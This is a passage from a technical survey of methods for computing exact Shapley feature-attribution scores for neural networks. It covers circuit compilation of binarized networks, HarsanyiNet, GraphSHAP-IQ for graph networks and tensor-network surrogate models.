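The circuit and the network gave identical scores, which shows that the translation works. The speed-up does not show that the circuit is faster than a well-written enumerator on a network of this size. With thirteen binary features, a complete table of the network's outputs has only 8,192 rows, less than half the number of nodes in the circuit. Bertossi and León's enumeration took almost five minutes per input, even though it had all the outputs ready in advance. The step-by-step addition described earlier would need only about 53,000 additions to turn those outputs into all the coalition values for one input.

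The computation can become exponential at two points. One is substituting each layer's formulas into the next, which can make the formulas grow exponentially and was the slow step in practice. Adding a new variable for each neuron is a common way to keep the formulas short, but Bertossi and León avoid it because the extra variables would be in the circuit alongside the features, and removing them afterwards could make the circuit non-deterministic.

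Compiling the formula can also take time exponential in its treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The graph has a node for every variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. In the housing example the treewidth is 12, the highest possible value for 13 variables, so the time can be exponential in the number of features. Better engineering can move the exponential step but can't remove it for all binarized networks unless FP equals #P, since a translation that always took polynomial time would let their scores be computed in polynomial time.

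### Networks built to reveal their scores

Instead of analysing a finished network, a developer can train one whose scores are easy to read off. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, do this for baseline SHAP with an idea that John Harsanyi published in 1963. The interaction $I(S)$ of a set of features is the part of its value that no smaller set accounts for:

$$I(S)=v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{\emptyset\ne L\subsetneq S}I(L).$$

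Each feature's Shapley score is its equal share of every interaction it takes part in,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

For "(a AND b) OR c" with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, the sets {c} and {a, b} each have interaction 1. The set of all three features has interaction −1, which corrects for double counting when both terms are true. Splitting each interaction equally among the features in its set gives the baseline scores found earlier: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for a and b, and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for c.

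In a HarsanyiNet, each hidden unit is assigned a fixed set of features and outputs 0 whenever any of them takes its reference value, so its output is an interaction of exactly that set. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units, so one forward pass gives every interaction. Each interaction is divided equally among the features in its set, and a feature's score is the sum of its shares.

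This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the network needs a separate unit for each interaction. An OR of 30 features has an interaction of 1 or −1 for every nonempty set of features. A HarsanyiNet would need more than a billion units to represent it exactly, even though each feature's score is simply 1/30 by symmetry. A HarsanyiNet of ordinary size is therefore less accurate on functions like this.

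An earlier design, ShapNet, limits each interaction to a few features. Chen and colleagues report that its designers allowed four, and that a forward run then takes about 16 times as much computation as in an ordinary network. A deeper version of ShapNet can represent larger interactions, but its scores are not guaranteed to be exact. Chen and colleagues found that HarsanyiNet performs significantly better. Neither design can explain a network already in use, because the developer has to train a new one.

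### Graph networks that add up local results

Some ordinary architectures also limit interactions to small groups of features. A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, and updates each node's numbers from those of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's numbers depend only on nodes within two steps of it. If the network then adds up the nodes' numbers and applies a linear output layer, features can interact only within a single two-step neighbourhood.

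*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute exact baseline scores for the nodes. Its algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, runs the network only on coalitions that fit inside a neighbourhood. In a chain of 30 atoms with a two-layer network, each neighbourhood has at most five atoms and 32 coalitions, so 960 runs are enough. For a real 30-atom molecule that a network had correctly classified as causing mutations, the algorithm needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion.

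The saving shrinks as neighbourhoods grow. If the network has many layers, or one node is connected to all the others, a single neighbourhood can contain the whole graph, and the method must then enumerate every subset of nodes. The scores explain the output layer's raw value for a class, not the class's probability.

The linear output layer is the restriction that may reduce accuracy. Suppose a molecule is toxic when it contains exactly one of two chemical groups, and the groups are too far apart to share a neighbourhood. The network can only add their separate contributions. If each group alone raises the sum above the threshold, both together raise it further, so the network wrongly classifies molecules with both groups as toxic. A deeper output network could learn this rule, but Muschalik and colleagues find that interactions then spread beyond the neighbourhoods, and the exact method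 no longer applies.

### Exact scores for a stand-in

When a network's architecture and number of features make exact computation impractical, an analyst can fit a simpler model to the network and compute that model's scores exactly. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) approximates a model's behaviour around an input with a tensor network, which generalizes the chain of matrices above. The running time grows quadratically with the number of features and polynomially with the sizes of the links between the tensors. On public tabular datasets, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method, at similar accuracy.

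These scores are exact only for the stand-in. If the stand-in's coalition values are all within $\varepsilon$ of the original network's, each score is within $2\varepsilon$ of the original's, by the same argument as for rounded weights. An error of up to 0.01 in the coalition values can therefore change a score by up to 0.02, which is enough to reverse the order of two features with similar scores. Testing every coalition to confirm that $\varepsilon$ is small would take the same $2^n$ values as enumeration, so in practice the analyst can test only a sample.
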